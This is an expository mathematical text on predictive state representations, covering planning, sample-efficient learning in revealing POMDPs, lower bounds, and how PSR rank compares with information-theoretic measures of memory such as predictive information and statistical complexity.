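A *policy tree* is a plan for a fixed number of steps. It consists of a first action and, for each observation that may follow, another policy tree for the remaining steps. Its *value* after a history is the expected sum of rewards from following it, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose that the expected reward for an action $a$ is a weighted sum of the core-test predictions, $p(Q\mid h)\cdot r_a$. Let $\pi$ be a tree that starts with $a$ and continues with $\pi_o$ after observation $o$. Its value is

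$$V_\pi(h)=p(Q\mid h)\cdot r_a+\gamma\sum_o p(ao\mid h)\,V_{\pi_o}(hao).$$

If the value of each smaller tree $\pi_o$ is the prediction vector times some fixed weights $\alpha_{\pi_o}$, then so is the value of $\pi$. The PSR update divides $p(Q\mid h)M_{ao}$ by $p(ao\mid h)$, and the sum multiplies by the same probability, so the two cancel:

$$V_\pi(h)=p(Q\mid h)\cdot\alpha_\pi,\qquad \alpha_\pi=r_a+\gamma\sum_o M_{ao}\,\alpha_{\pi_o}.$$

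An optimal agent picks the tree with the highest value at its current prediction vector. The optimal value is therefore the maximum of finitely many linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex, as it is for belief states. *Value iteration* computes the weights for one-step trees, then two-step trees, and so on.

In the float/reset system, suppose that a float always pays 0.7, that a reset pays 1 if it shows 1 and nothing otherwise, and that there is no discounting. With one step left, the agent should reset only if $x_0$, the probability that a reset shows 1, is above 0.7. This happens only right after a reset. With two steps left, there are four plans to compare:

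| plan | value | weights on $(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| reset, reset | $x_0+1$ | $(2,0,-12,0,16)$ |
| reset, float | $x_0+0.7$ | $(1.7,0,-8.4,0,11.2)$ |
| float, reset | $0.7+x_1$ | $(0.7,1,-8.4,0,11.2)$ |
| float, float | $1.4$ | $(1.4,0,-16.8,0,22.4)$ |

The agent should now reset if $x_0$ is above 0.4. After one float, $x_0$ is 0.5 and two resets are worth 1.5. After three floats, $x_0$ is 0.375 and two floats are better. The two mixed plans are never best, so the planner can discard their weights. With three or more steps left, a reset is always the best first action.

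Discarding such plans matters because the number of trees grows quickly with depth. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 two-step trees, 128 three-step trees and more than two billion five-step trees. A PSR can shorten the weight vectors, but it does not remove this difficulty. Finding an optimal policy for a known POMDP is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

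### Rewards that the predictions miss

In a POMDP, the expected reward is always linear in the belief state, since it is the average of the rewards in the hidden states weighted by the beliefs. It need not be linear in the prediction vector. Baisero and Amato (2021) worked out when it is linear in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*. If the system can reach all its hidden states, a linear PSR can express the rewards if and only if, for each action, the vector of rewards across the hidden states is a weighted sum of the outcome vectors of the core tests. This condition always holds if the rank equals the number of hidden states, as in the float/reset system.

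If a system has only one possible observation, every test succeeds with certainty, so a single core test is enough and the predictive state is always the number 1. The system may still move between hidden states with different rewards, but no function of the predictive state, linear or not, can track those changes.

Their main example, the *load/unload* problem, shows how this affects planning. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells and sees only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between. It earns a reward of 1 when it arrives at the loading end without a load or at the unloading end with one. The problem has ten hidden states, because the agent may or may not have a load in each cell. The load never affects what the agent sees, so the rank is 5 and the PSR merges the two states of each cell. The agent can still tell from its history whether it has a load,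 by remembering which end it visited last.

The closest linear approximation to the rewards gives 0.5 to each of the four states at the two ends. The best plan for these rewards is to walk to one end and stay there, whereas the best plan for the true rewards is to keep walking back and forth. In Baisero and Amato's simulations, the plan for the approximate rewards earned an average true return of 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the optimal plan and 1.2 for random actions. The plan for the approximate rewards earned 9.1 when measured by those rewards.

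Eight of the 63 standard test problems examined had rewards that a PSR cannot express. Value iteration converged on six of these eight, and the PSR's plan was worse than the optimal one in five of those six. In the sixth, every plan earned the same reward, including random actions.

One remedy is to include the reward in each observation. This changes the problem, because the agent can then use past rewards to infer the hidden state. Designers often have rewards during training that the agent will not see once deployed.

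Baisero and Amato instead extend the tests. An *intent* is a test $q$ followed by one more action $z$, and its value is the probability of $q$ times the expected reward for $z$ afterwards. They also allow $z$ to be an artificial action that always gives a reward of 1, which makes the value equal to the probability of $q$. If $q$ is the empty test and $z$ a real action, the value is the expected immediate reward. One set of *core intents* can therefore determine all test predictions and all expected rewards. The resulting *reward-predictive state representation* updates its state and computes its plans with the same formulas as a PSR. It never needs more core intents than there are hidden states, though it may need more than the PSR's number of core tests. In all six problems, its plans achieved the same reward as the POMDP's optimal plans, up to small numerical differences.

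The problem does not arise if the reward is a known function of the observation and the action, because its expected value is then a weighted sum of test predictions. Most theoretical work on learning assumes such a reward, as do all the results below.

### Low rank and the combination lock

In the usual reinforcement learning setting, the system restarts for each *episode* of $H$ steps. The learner chooses how to act in each episode and tries to find, in as few episodes as possible, a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Random actions, which Boots and colleagues used in their experiments, would not be enough if only a particular series of actions led to the informative parts of the system.

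The usual measure of a system's complexity in this work is its *PSR rank* $d$. This is the largest rank, over all steps $h$, of the part of the system-dynamics matrix that contains only histories of length $h$. Like the linear dimension, it never exceeds the number of hidden states $S$. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* constructs a process for which any POMDP needs exponentially more hidden states than a PSR needs core tests.

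A low rank does not guarantee that learning is cheap. Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, prove this with a version of a combination lock. The lock has two good hidden states, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and two bad ones, $b_1$ and $b_2$. It starts in one of the four at random and works as follows:

- At each of the first $H-1$ steps, one of the $A$ actions is correct. In a good state, the correct action leads to $g_1$ or $g_2$ with equal probability, and any other action leads to $b_1$ or $b_2$.
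- From a bad state, every action leads to $b_1$ or $b_2$ with equal probability.
- Before the last step, the agent sees $u_1$ in $g_1$ and $b_1$, and $u_2$ in $g_2$ and $b_2$.
- At the last step, it sees $u_1$ and earns 1 in a good state, and sees $u_2$ and earns nothing in a bad one.

Until the last step, the observations are fair coin tosses whatever the agent does, so they carry no information about the correct actions. The agent can only try whole combinations and see whether it earns the reward. With ten actions and seven steps there are a million combinations. The right one succeeds only when the lock starts in a good state, which happens half the time, so random actions succeed about once in two million episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to $A^{H-1}$ to have an even chance of finding a policy within $1/4$ of the best.

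The PSR rank of the lock is only 2. After any number of steps there are two possible sets of predictions, one for histories in which every action was correct and one for all other histories. The core tests are hard to find. A test can distinguish the two kinds of history only if it contains all the remaining correct actions and the final observation, so writing down a two-test PSR for the lock requires already knowing the combination.

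More symbols do not necessarily help either. If the lock shows one of four new symbols at random whenever it would have shown $u_2$, there are five observations for four hidden states, but the problem is as hard as before.

### Limiting how far errors grow

Jin and colleagues make learning feasible by assuming that the observations reveal enough about the hidden state. Let $\mathbb O_h$ be the table of emission probabilities at step $h$, with a column for each hidden state. They require its smallest singular value to be at least some $\alpha>0$ at every step. In the lock, $g_1$ and $b_1$ have identical columns before the last step, so the smallest singular value of $\mathbb O_h$ is zero at those steps.

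If the condition holds, we can write the system as an OOM whose state is the list of probabilities of the next observation. The operator for seeing $o$ and then taking action $a$ is

$$B_h(a,o)=\mathbb O_{h+1}\,T_h(a)\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathbb O_h(o\mid\cdot)\big)\,\mathbb O_h^+ .$$

The factors apply from right to left. The pseudo-inverse $\mathbb O_h^+$ turns probabilities of observations into probabilities of hidden states. The diagonal matrix weights each state by its probability of emitting $o$. The transition matrix $T_h(a)$ then moves the probabilities to the next step, and $\mathbb O_{h+1}$ turns them into probabilities of the next observation.

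A learner has only estimates of these operators, and an error at one step carries through all later steps. The pseudo-inverse can multiply the total size of an error by up to $\sqrt S/\alpha$. With $S=4$ and $\alpha=0.1$ that factor is 20, and if it applied at each of ten steps, the error could grow about $10^{13}$-fold.

The error grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt S/\alpha$, however long the episode. Each $\mathbb O_{h+1}$ cancels with the pseudo-inverse $\mathbb O_{h+1}^+$ in the following operator, so only the first pseudo-inverse remains. The other factors contain ordinary probabilities and cannot increase the total error, summed over all observation sequences possible under a given policy. For the two-state HMM used in earlier sections, $\alpha$ is 0.286 and the factor is at most 4.9.

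Some hidden states may also be so hard to reach that the learner can never estimate the operators well for them. Jin and colleagues' bound multiplies the error for each state by the probability of visiting it, so rarely visited states add little to the bound.

Their algorithm keeps every model consistent with the data so far. It picks the model and policy with the highest predicted value, tries the policy and updates its counts. Either the policy does about as well as predicted, in which case it is close to optimal, or the new data help to rule the model out. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in $H$, $S$, $A$, the number of observations $O$ and $1/\alpha$, and grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$. However, choosing the model and policy can take more than polynomial time. For systems with deterministic transitions, Jin and colleagues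 give a different algorithm that is efficient in both episodes and computation.

The *multi-step* version of the revealing condition requires only that the next $m$ observations, together with the $m-1$ actions between them, distinguish the hidden states. The known bounds contain a factor of about $A^m$ because the learner has to try different action sequences. The combination lock meets this condition if $m=H$, but the factor is then $A^H$, which is no better than trying every combination.

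### From hidden states to core histories

*PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* extends these results to PSRs, which need not have hidden states. A PSR of rank $d$ has $d$ *core histories*, and the prediction vector of every other history is a weighted sum of theirs. The paper calls a PSR *regular* if the core histories can be chosen so that these weights are never too large. Formally, the pseudo-inverse of $K_h$, the matrix of the core histories' prediction vectors, may increase the $\ell_1$ norm of a vector by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. The core histories thus take the place of hidden states, and the core tests that of observations.

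This gave the first polynomial bound for finding a policy close to the best one in a PSR. Earlier guarantees covered only systems whose optimal values depend on the current observation, or compared the learned policy only with short-memory policies.

*Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* replaces these conditions with a direct limit on the growth of errors. Take an error $e$ in the prediction vector at any step and apply the operators for all the remaining steps. This gives an error for every possible continuation $\tau$ of the episode. Let $\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that a policy $\pi$ chooses the actions in $\tau$ when it sees the observations in $\tau$. The PSR is *B-stable* with parameter $\Lambda$ if, for every $e$ and every policy,

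$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,\big|(B_H\cdots B_h\,e)(\tau)\big|\;\le\;\Lambda\,\lVert e\rVert_*.$$

The norm $\lVert e\rVert_*$ measures the size of the error $e$. It is at most the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $e$, and at least that sum divided by $\sqrt{U_A}$, where $U_A$ is the number of different action sequences in the core tests. If $\Lambda=1$, errors never grow in this norm.

The number of episodes that is enough to learn a B-stable PSR is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

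$$\frac{d\,A\,U_A\,H^2\,\Lambda^2\,\log N}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $N$ is roughly the number of models needed to approximate every candidate model closely. The bound is linear in the rank apart from $\log N$, which grows roughly with the number of free parameters. The learner must know a set of core tests in advance, but it need not be the smallest such set.

Several earlier conditions are special cases. The table leaves out the logarithmic factors, including $\log N$:

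| system | $\Lambda$ is at most | earlier bound | bound from B-stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| regular PSR | $\sqrt{U_A}/\alpha$ | $d^4A^4U_A^9H^6/(\alpha^6\varepsilon^2)$ | $dA\,U_A^2H^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| $m$-step revealing POMDP | $\sqrt S/\alpha$ | $S^4A^{6m-4}H^6/(\alpha^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $S^2A^mH^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| POMDP in which the last $m$ observations determine the hidden state | 1 | $d'A^mH^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $d'A^mH^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

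In the last row, $d'$ is the rank of the transition table. For a regular PSR with $d=5$, $A=2$, $U_A=4$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the new expression is smaller by a factor of about 260 million, even before counting the powers of $H$. The systems have not changed, so most of the old bound came from the proof method rather than the difficulty of the problem.

### Lower bounds

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, show how much of the remaining cost is unavoidable. For one-step revealing POMDPs, they prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of

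$$\frac{S\sqrt O\,A\,H}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, unless $H$ is so small that trying every combination is cheaper. The best upper bound also contains $1/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$, so the dependence on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ is settled. The remaining gap between the two bounds, leaving $H$ aside, is a factor of $S\sqrt O$ when there are many observations. For multi-step revealing POMDPs, the lower bound grows at least as $S^{1.5}$, whereas in a fully observable system the cost grows only in proportion to $S$.

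The proof for the multi-step case uses a combination lock with an extra action that ends the episode without a reward but shows the learner a symbol as a clue. In a bad state, the symbol is drawn uniformly from about $O$ symbols, while in a good state its distribution differs from uniform by a small amount $\sigma$. Even the right first move leads to a good state only with probability $\varepsilon$, so the learner has to detect a difference of size $\sigma\varepsilon$. This takes about $\sqrt O/(\sigma\varepsilon)^2$ samples for each possible first move. The lock is $\alpha$-revealing with $\alpha$ proportional to $\sigma$, so a smaller $\alpha$ makes the clues weaker.

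In the same lock, a learner can lose a lot of reward while it is learning. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses over all episodes compared with the best policy. In one-step revealing POMDPs, regret can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of episodes $T$. In the multi-step case, the actions that reveal the state may differ from the actions that earn rewards, so the learner has to give up reward to learn. Chen and colleagues prove that regret must then grow at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, unless it grows exponentially with the horizon. Over a million episodes, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

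### Quantum systems with memory

In March 2026, *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* extended the one-step results to systems whose hidden memory is a quantum state. At each step the agent chooses a measurement, which produces an outcome and disturbs the memory. The paper's counterpart of the revealing condition is that a linear *recovery map* can reconstruct the memory after the measurement from the outcome probabilities alone. A number $\kappa$ bounds how much this map can magnify errors.

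The earlier proofs rely on matrices of non-negative probabilities, which a quantum system does not have. But each recovery map after the first cancels with the measurement before it, leaving a series of physical quantum operations, which cannot make errors larger. Errors therefore grow by a factor of at most $\kappa$, compared with at most $\sqrt S/\alpha$ in the classical case. Regret over $K$ episodes grows as $\kappa^2\sqrt K$ times a polynomial in the size of the problem. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt K$ in general, even if $\kappa=1$.

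The bounds for POMDPs described above grow with the number of actions, but an agent can choose from a continuous range of quantum measurements. The paper solves this by separating the errors in the unknown memory dynamics from the measurement, which the agent knows. The bound then depends on the number of linearly independent measurement effects instead of the number of actions. There are at most $(O-1)S^2$ such effects if the memory has dimension $S$ and each measurement has $O$ outcomes.

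One application is an agent that extracts energy from a series of correlated quantum states. If the reward is the energy stored, regret is exactly the energy lost through not knowing the source. In simulations with episodes of three to five steps, the loss per episode shrank as the agent learned. The theory requires that a single measurement reveal enough about the memory. The paper leaves open the multi-step revealing case, in which the agent has to combine several measurements.

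### Planning with a short window

These learning guarantees limit the number of episodes needed, mostly without limiting computing time. The combination lock is hard to learn but trivial to plan for, since someone who knows the model can simply enter the combination. Revealing POMDPs can be learned in few episodes, but exact planning in them may take a very long time.

A window of recent history can be enough for approximate planning. In 2022 Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi studied *observable* POMDPs, in which any two beliefs about the hidden state give distributions over the next observation that differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between the beliefs. In the two-state HMM, this fraction is 0.3. The condition is a variant of one-step revealing.

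In such a system, a wrong initial belief fades as observations come in. Suppose one observer of the two-state HMM is sure it starts in state 1, and another is sure it starts in state 2. If both then see a run of $a$'s, the probabilities they give to state 1 differ by 0.75 after one $a$, 0.41 after two, 0.28 after three and 0.17 after four. A planner can therefore ignore everything before the last $L$ steps, assume some fixed belief at that point, and apply Bayes' rule to those $L$ steps. The error may shrink more slowly after other observations, but Golowich and colleagues prove that on average it shrinks exponentially with $L$.

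The planner can then treat each window as the state of a fully observable system and find the best action for every window by working backwards from the last step. There are $(AO)^L$ windows. Because errors shrink exponentially as $L$ grows, $L$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of $S/\varepsilon$ and of the episode length. The running time is therefore *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that its exponent grows like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, which is much faster than exponential time but slower than polynomial time.

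Golowich and colleagues also proved that no algorithm could do substantially better, assuming the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The lower bound for planning therefore no longer rules out a polynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs. The quasi-polynomial algorithm's guarantee does not depend on the hypothesis.

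The other hardness results in this section do not depend on the hypothesis. The lower bounds on the number of episodes hold regardless of computing power, because they concern how much information the learner has. Exact planning is also unconditionally PSPACE-complete, but this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if PSPACE is larger than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. As Jin and colleagues note, the evidence that estimating the parameters of general HMMs is computationally hard comes from a different problem, learning a parity function from noisy examples.

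## Finite dimension and finite information: how rank compares with bits

Rank counts the coordinates of a linear state vector, and each coordinate may need any number of digits. Memory in bits is a separate quantity. It has two standard measures for a stationary process that has already run for a very long time. Both use *entropy*, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2p_i$, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record a random outcome. The *mutual information* of two random quantities, $I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$, is the number of bits saved by recording them together instead of separately.

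The *predictive information* $E$ of a process is the mutual information between its whole past and its whole future. Its *statistical complexity* $C$ is the entropy of its predictive state. Two pasts lead to the same predictive state if they give the same prediction for every test, so $C$ is the average memory needed to store exactly what matters about the past for prediction. The past affects the future only through the predictive state, so $E$ is also the mutual information between this state and the future. This can't exceed the state's entropy, so $E\le C$.

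Löhr (2010), in *Models of Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes and Associated Complexity Measures*, proves that no sufficient statistic of the past has entropy below $C$, even if the statistic may use random numbers. If two pasts have different predictive states, a sufficient statistic never takes the same value after both. It therefore determines the predictive state, so its entropy is at least that of the predictive state.

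A noisy two-state chain will serve as an example throughout. The hidden state is 0 or 1. At each step a channel reports the state, wrongly with probability 0.1, and the state then switches with probability 0.3. The uncertainty about the next report is 1 bit before any reports, 0.9522 bits after one and 0.9511 after two, and it converges to 0.9510, the *entropy rate* of the process. Predictive information is the sum of the amounts by which these uncertainties exceed the entropy rate, so here $E\approx0.0490+0.0011+\dots\approx0.05$ bits. Past reports help very little in predicting future ones, and almost all of the help comes from the latest report.

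### Predictive information is at most the logarithm of the rank

Löhr listed it as an open problem whether $E\le\log_2 r$ holds for every process of rank $r$. It does, and the proof is short. Let $h$ run over all past blocks of some fixed length and $t$ over all future blocks of some fixed length, leaving out blocks of probability zero. Let $P(h,t)$ be the probability of $h$ followed by $t$. Divide each entry by the square roots of the probabilities of its row and its column:

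$$Q(h,t)=\frac{P(h,t)}{\sqrt{P(h)P(t)}}.$$

The table $P$ is part of the Hankel matrix, so its rank is at most $r$. Multiplying rows and columns by positive numbers does not change the rank, so $Q$ also has at most $r$ non-zero singular values.

None of them exceeds 1. The largest singular value is the maximum of $\sum u_hQ(h,t)v_t$ over all vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1. Since $xy\le\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ for any two numbers,

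$$\sum_{h,t}u_hQ(h,t)v_t\le\frac12\sum_{h,t}P(h,t)\left(\frac{u_h^2}{P(h)}+\frac{v_t^2}{P(t)}\right)=\frac12\Big(\sum_hu_h^2+\sum_tv_t^2\Big)=1.$$

The squared singular values of any matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries. For $Q$ this sum is $1+\chi^2$, where the statistic $\chi^2$ measures how far two quantities are from being independent. At most $r$ of the squared singular values are non-zero and each is at most 1, so $1+\chi^2\le r$.

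Mutual information is the average of the logarithm of $P(h,t)/(P(h)P(t))$, and the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Therefore

$$I(h;t)\le\log_2\sum_{h,t}\frac{P(h,t)^2}{P(h)P(t)}=\log_2(1+\chi^2)\le\log_2r.$$

The bound does not depend on the length of the blocks. As they grow, the mutual information rises to $E$, so $E\le\log_2r$.

For the noisy chain and blocks of length one, two successive reports agree with probability 0.628, so $Q$ has 0.628 on its diagonal and 0.372 elsewhere. Its singular values are 1 and 0.256. The proof gives a bound of $\log_2(1.0655)=0.092$ bits on the mutual information between two neighbouring reports, and the true value is 0.048 bits. The singular value 1 always appears because probabilities sum to one. The others are correlations between features of the past and features of the future. Small correlations add little to this bound,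 whereas the bound $\log_2 r$ counts every non-zero correlation as 1.

An HMM allows a more direct argument, because the past and the future are independent given the present hidden state $W$. The past therefore carries at most as much information about the future as $W$ does, which is at most $H(W)$. With $n$ hidden states this is at most $\log_2n$, as Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) note in *Prediction with a Short Memory*. Since $r\le n$, the rank bound is at least as good as $\log_2n$. It also covers the probability clock, which has no finite HMM but whose rank of 3 limits $E$ to 1.58 bits. But $H(W)$ may be far below $\log_2r$ when the chain spends nearly all its time in one state.

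The rank bound does not carry over to systems with actions unless one fixes how the agent behaves. Suppose a system always shows the same observation, so its rank is 1, and an agent picks a hundred random left or right moves and then repeats that sequence forever. The past and future action-observation sequences share 100 bits, all of them from the agent.

### Four processes

The inequality $E\le\log_2r$ is nearly all that rank and bits have in common. The table compares them for four processes.

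| process | rank | fewest hidden states | predictive information | statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a random $k$-bit word, repeated for ever | $2^k$ | $2^k$ | $k$ bits | $k$ bits |
| the noisy two-state chain | 2 | 2 | 0.05 bits | infinite |
| the probability clock | 3 | no finite HMM | 0.07 bits | 1.80 bits |
| marks with gaps of length $k$, probability proportional to $1/k^3$ | infinite | no finite HMM | 0.19 bits | 1.69 bits |

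**The repeated word.** As in the earlier example of ten repeated coin tosses, each possible word determines a different future, so the rank is $2^k$. An HMM can use the next $k$ symbols as its hidden state. An observer who has seen the past knows the whole word, which carries $k$ bits, so the bound $E\le\log_2 r$ holds with equality.

Equality depends on the words being equally likely. Suppose $k=10$ and the source draws a random word only one time in a hundred, otherwise repeating a word of ten zeros. The rank is still 1,024, but the predictive information and the statistical complexity drop from 10 bits to 0.18. Löhr explains why. If a source chooses at the start among several *ergodic* processes and then follows the chosen one for ever, its rank is the sum of their ranks, whatever the probabilities of the choice. (A process is ergodic if it does not itself split in this way.) The source's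 predictive information and statistical complexity are each the average over the component processes plus the entropy of the choice.

Bits can also mislead about how much there is to predict. Löhr's example is a source that picks one of two coins, with chances of heads $0.5+\epsilon$ and $0.5-\epsilon$, and tosses it forever. The rank is 2, and both $E$ and $C$ are exactly 1 bit however small $\epsilon$ is, because an infinite past reveals which coin it is. At $\epsilon=0$, both $E$ and $C$ drop to zero. When $\epsilon$ is tiny, knowing the coin hardly improves any single prediction, and $E$ reaches a whole bit only because it adds up the benefit over an infinite future.

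**The noisy chain.** Let $x$ be the belief that the hidden state is 1, just before the next report. The belief after a report of 1 or of 0 is

$$f_1(x)=0.3+0.4\,\frac{0.9x}{0.1+0.8x},\qquad f_0(x)=0.3+0.4\,\frac{0.1x}{0.9-0.8x}.$$

In the long run, all beliefs lie between 0.320 and 0.680. From any belief in that range, a report of 1 leads to a new belief between 0.624 and 0.680, and a report of 0 leads to one between 0.320 and 0.376. Both update functions are strictly increasing, so neither maps two different beliefs to the same value.

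If two pasts differ, their beliefs lie in separate ranges just after the latest report on which they differ, and the identical reports that follow cannot make the beliefs equal. Every past therefore has its own belief. There are uncountably many infinite pasts, each with probability zero, so the entropy of the exact belief is infinite. An observer who started only $n$ reports ago has $2^n$ possible beliefs. Their entropy is that of the reports, about $0.951n+0.05$ bits, so storing the exact belief takes as many bits as storing the entire history.

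The same argument holds whenever the channel's error rate is below the probability of a switch and that probability is below one half. Löhr proves the result for a related two-state HMM. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, trace the discovery to David Blackwell, who found in the 1950s that computing the entropy rate of such processes requires tracking infinitely many beliefs.

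One bit of hidden state is enough to *simulate* the process, but predicting it takes infinite memory. A program can draw a hidden state at random from the current belief, forget everything else and run the chain from there. The continuation then has exactly the right distribution given the past. But the stored bit does not determine the probability of the next report given the past, and generating a second, independent continuation would require the belief again. Löhr calls the smallest hidden-state entropy of any HMM for a process its *generative complexity*, and shows that it lies between $E$ and $C$.

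The gap can also be large when $C$ is finite. In another of Löhr's examples, state 0 either emits a 0 and stays or emits a 1 and moves to state 1, with equal probability. State 1 always emits a 1, and returns to state 0 with probability $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.001$, the hidden state has an entropy of 0.021 bits, which is an upper bound on $E$. But an exact predictor has to count the 1s since the last 0, because each count gives a different prediction. A 0 appears only about once in a thousand steps, so the count is usually in the hundreds or thousands, and the statistical complexity $C$ is at least 9.97 bits. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, $C$ grows without limit while $E$ goes to zero.

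Sharan and colleagues also warn, more generally, that an ideal predictor may need more memory than the mutual information of past and future. They cite a result from Harsha and colleagues that gives pairs of random quantities for which the required memory string is exponentially longer than the mutual information.

**The clock.** Each $b$ resets the probability clock, and its state never repeats during a run of $a$'s, so the predictive state is determined by the number of $a$'s since the last $b$. There are infinitely many predictive states, but long runs are rare. The stationary probability of a count of $t$ is $P(a^t)/1.905$, where 1.905 is the sum of $P(a^t)$ over all $t$. The counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.525, 0.287, 0.115 and 0.035, and the entropy of the whole distribution, which is the statistical complexity, is 1.80 bits. The rank is 3 and $\log_2 3=1.58$, so a finite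 statistical complexity can exceed the logarithm of the rank.

Nothing before the last $b$ or after the next one affects the predictive information, so it equals the mutual information between the number of $a$'s since the last $b$ and the number still to come before the next one. This is about 0.07 bits.

**Marks with long gaps.** The last process emits 1s at random intervals and 0s in between. Successive 1s are $k$ steps apart with probability $k^{-3}/1.202$. If the rank were finite, these probabilities would satisfy a fixed linear recurrence, like the one that connects each $P(a^t)$ of the clock to the three before it. A sequence that satisfies such a recurrence and tends to zero must shrink exponentially, but $1/k^3$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The rank is therefore infinite.

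The predictive state is the number of steps since the last 1. The long-run probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps are 0.731, 0.123, 0.047 and 0.024, and for large $m$ the probability of $m$ steps is about $0.30/m^2$. These probabilities fall fast enough for the entropy to be finite, 1.69 bits. A predictor can store the state in a counter that needs few digits on average. A linear model would need infinitely many coordinates, because the probability of a 1 when $m$ steps have passed since the last 1 falls off like $2/m$, which no finite set of linear updates produces exactly.

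The clock and this last process have almost the same statistical complexity, although the clock has rank 3 and the other has infinite rank. Some processes have infinite predictive information, and by the bound they also have infinite rank. Löhr proves that such processes are typical in a precise sense, since every stationary process has some of them arbitrarily close to it, and the set of processes with at most a given number of bits is closed.

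### How fast the cost of the exact state diverges

If the statistical complexity is infinite, it no longer distinguishes one process from another. Jurgens and Crutchfield therefore measure how fast the cost grows with precision. They divide the space of beliefs into cells of width $\epsilon$ and compute the entropy $H(\epsilon)$ of the cell that contains the current belief. If the predictive states correspond one to one to beliefs, the *statistical complexity dimension* is

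$$d=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{H(\epsilon)}{\log_2(1/\epsilon)}.$$

The information dimension of the predictive states is the number of extra bits of memory needed for each extra binary digit of precision. For an HMM with $n$ hidden states it is at most $n-1$, because the probabilities in a belief add up to one and so have $n-1$ free coordinates. It is zero if there are finitely many predictive states.

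With two hidden states, and updates whose ranges do not overlap, the dimension is the entropy rate divided by the average rate at which reports shrink differences between beliefs. The noisy chain meets this condition, and its dimension is easy to compute. The slope of $f_1$ or $f_0$ at a belief $x$ is $0.036/p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the report given $x$, and $0.036=0.4\times0.9\times0.1$ is the determinant of the observable operator for either report. The average of $-\log_2p$ is the entropy rate, so the average of the logarithm of the slope is

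$$\log_2 0.036+2\times0.951=-2.894.$$

A report thus typically shrinks a difference between two beliefs about 7.4-fold. To know the belief to precision $\epsilon$, one needs the last $\log_2(1/\epsilon)/2.894$ reports, at 0.951 bits each, so

$$d=\frac{0.951}{2.894}\approx0.33.$$

Storing the belief a thousand times more precisely takes about 3.3 extra bits. The set of beliefs has dimension less than 1 because, like the Cantor set, it has gaps at every scale.

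The cells have to contain predictive states, not just beliefs. Jurgens and Crutchfield give a two-state HMM whose beliefs form the Cantor set, obtained by repeatedly removing the middle third of every interval. Such a model can be built from tosses of a fair coin, where each toss moves a hidden state that has no effect on later tosses. After tails the belief goes from $x$ to $x/3$, and after heads to $(x+2)/3$. The formula gives a dimension of $1/\log_23=0.63$. But the output is just a fair coin, so there is only one predictive state and the true dimension is zero. The process has rank 1, which shows that the hidden state is redundant. Jurgens and Crutchfield regard such cases as rare and easy to check for.

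In another of their examples, with three hidden states and three symbols, one parameter controls how strongly the symbols depend on the state. When it equals $1/3$, the symbols are equally likely from every state, and the dimension is zero. At most nearby values the dimension is close to 2, the largest possible, although the beliefs fill only a tiny region. Like the bit that identifies one of two nearly identical coins, the dimension does not measure how much the stored information improves the predictions.

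If the ranges of the updates overlap, pasts that end in different symbols may lead to the same belief, and the formula gives only an upper bound. In *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) correct for this by subtracting the *ambiguity rate* from the entropy rate. The ambiguity rate is the joint entropy of the previous state and the latest symbol, given the present state. It measures how quickly the predictive state loses information about the past. With two hidden states, the corrected dimension is this difference divided by the rate of shrinking.

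The two rates balance in the report's earlier source with states A, B and C, which belongs to a family of processes that Jurgens and Crutchfield work out. Its predictive state is the number of 0s since the last 1. In the long run this count equals $n$ with probability $(n+1)/2^{n+2}$, and the statistical complexity is 2.71 bits. Each new symbol brings 0.678 bits on average. A 1 occurs at a quarter of the steps and erases the preceding count, whose entropy is also 2.71 bits. Erasure therefore removes $2.71/4=0.678$ bits per step, the same amount that arrives, so the dimension is zero.

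### Grassberger's objections

Peter Grassberger introduced statistical complexity in 1986 under the name *forecasting complexity*. In *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield* (2025), he disputes much of this work. Among other things, he objects to calling the set of predictive states uncountable. A real observer starts at some finite time and has seen a finite sequence. There are only countably many finite sequences, so there are only countably many predictive states. Their *closure*, which adds the limits that infinite pasts would reach, is uncountable, just as the rational numbers are countable but their closure, the real numbers, is not.

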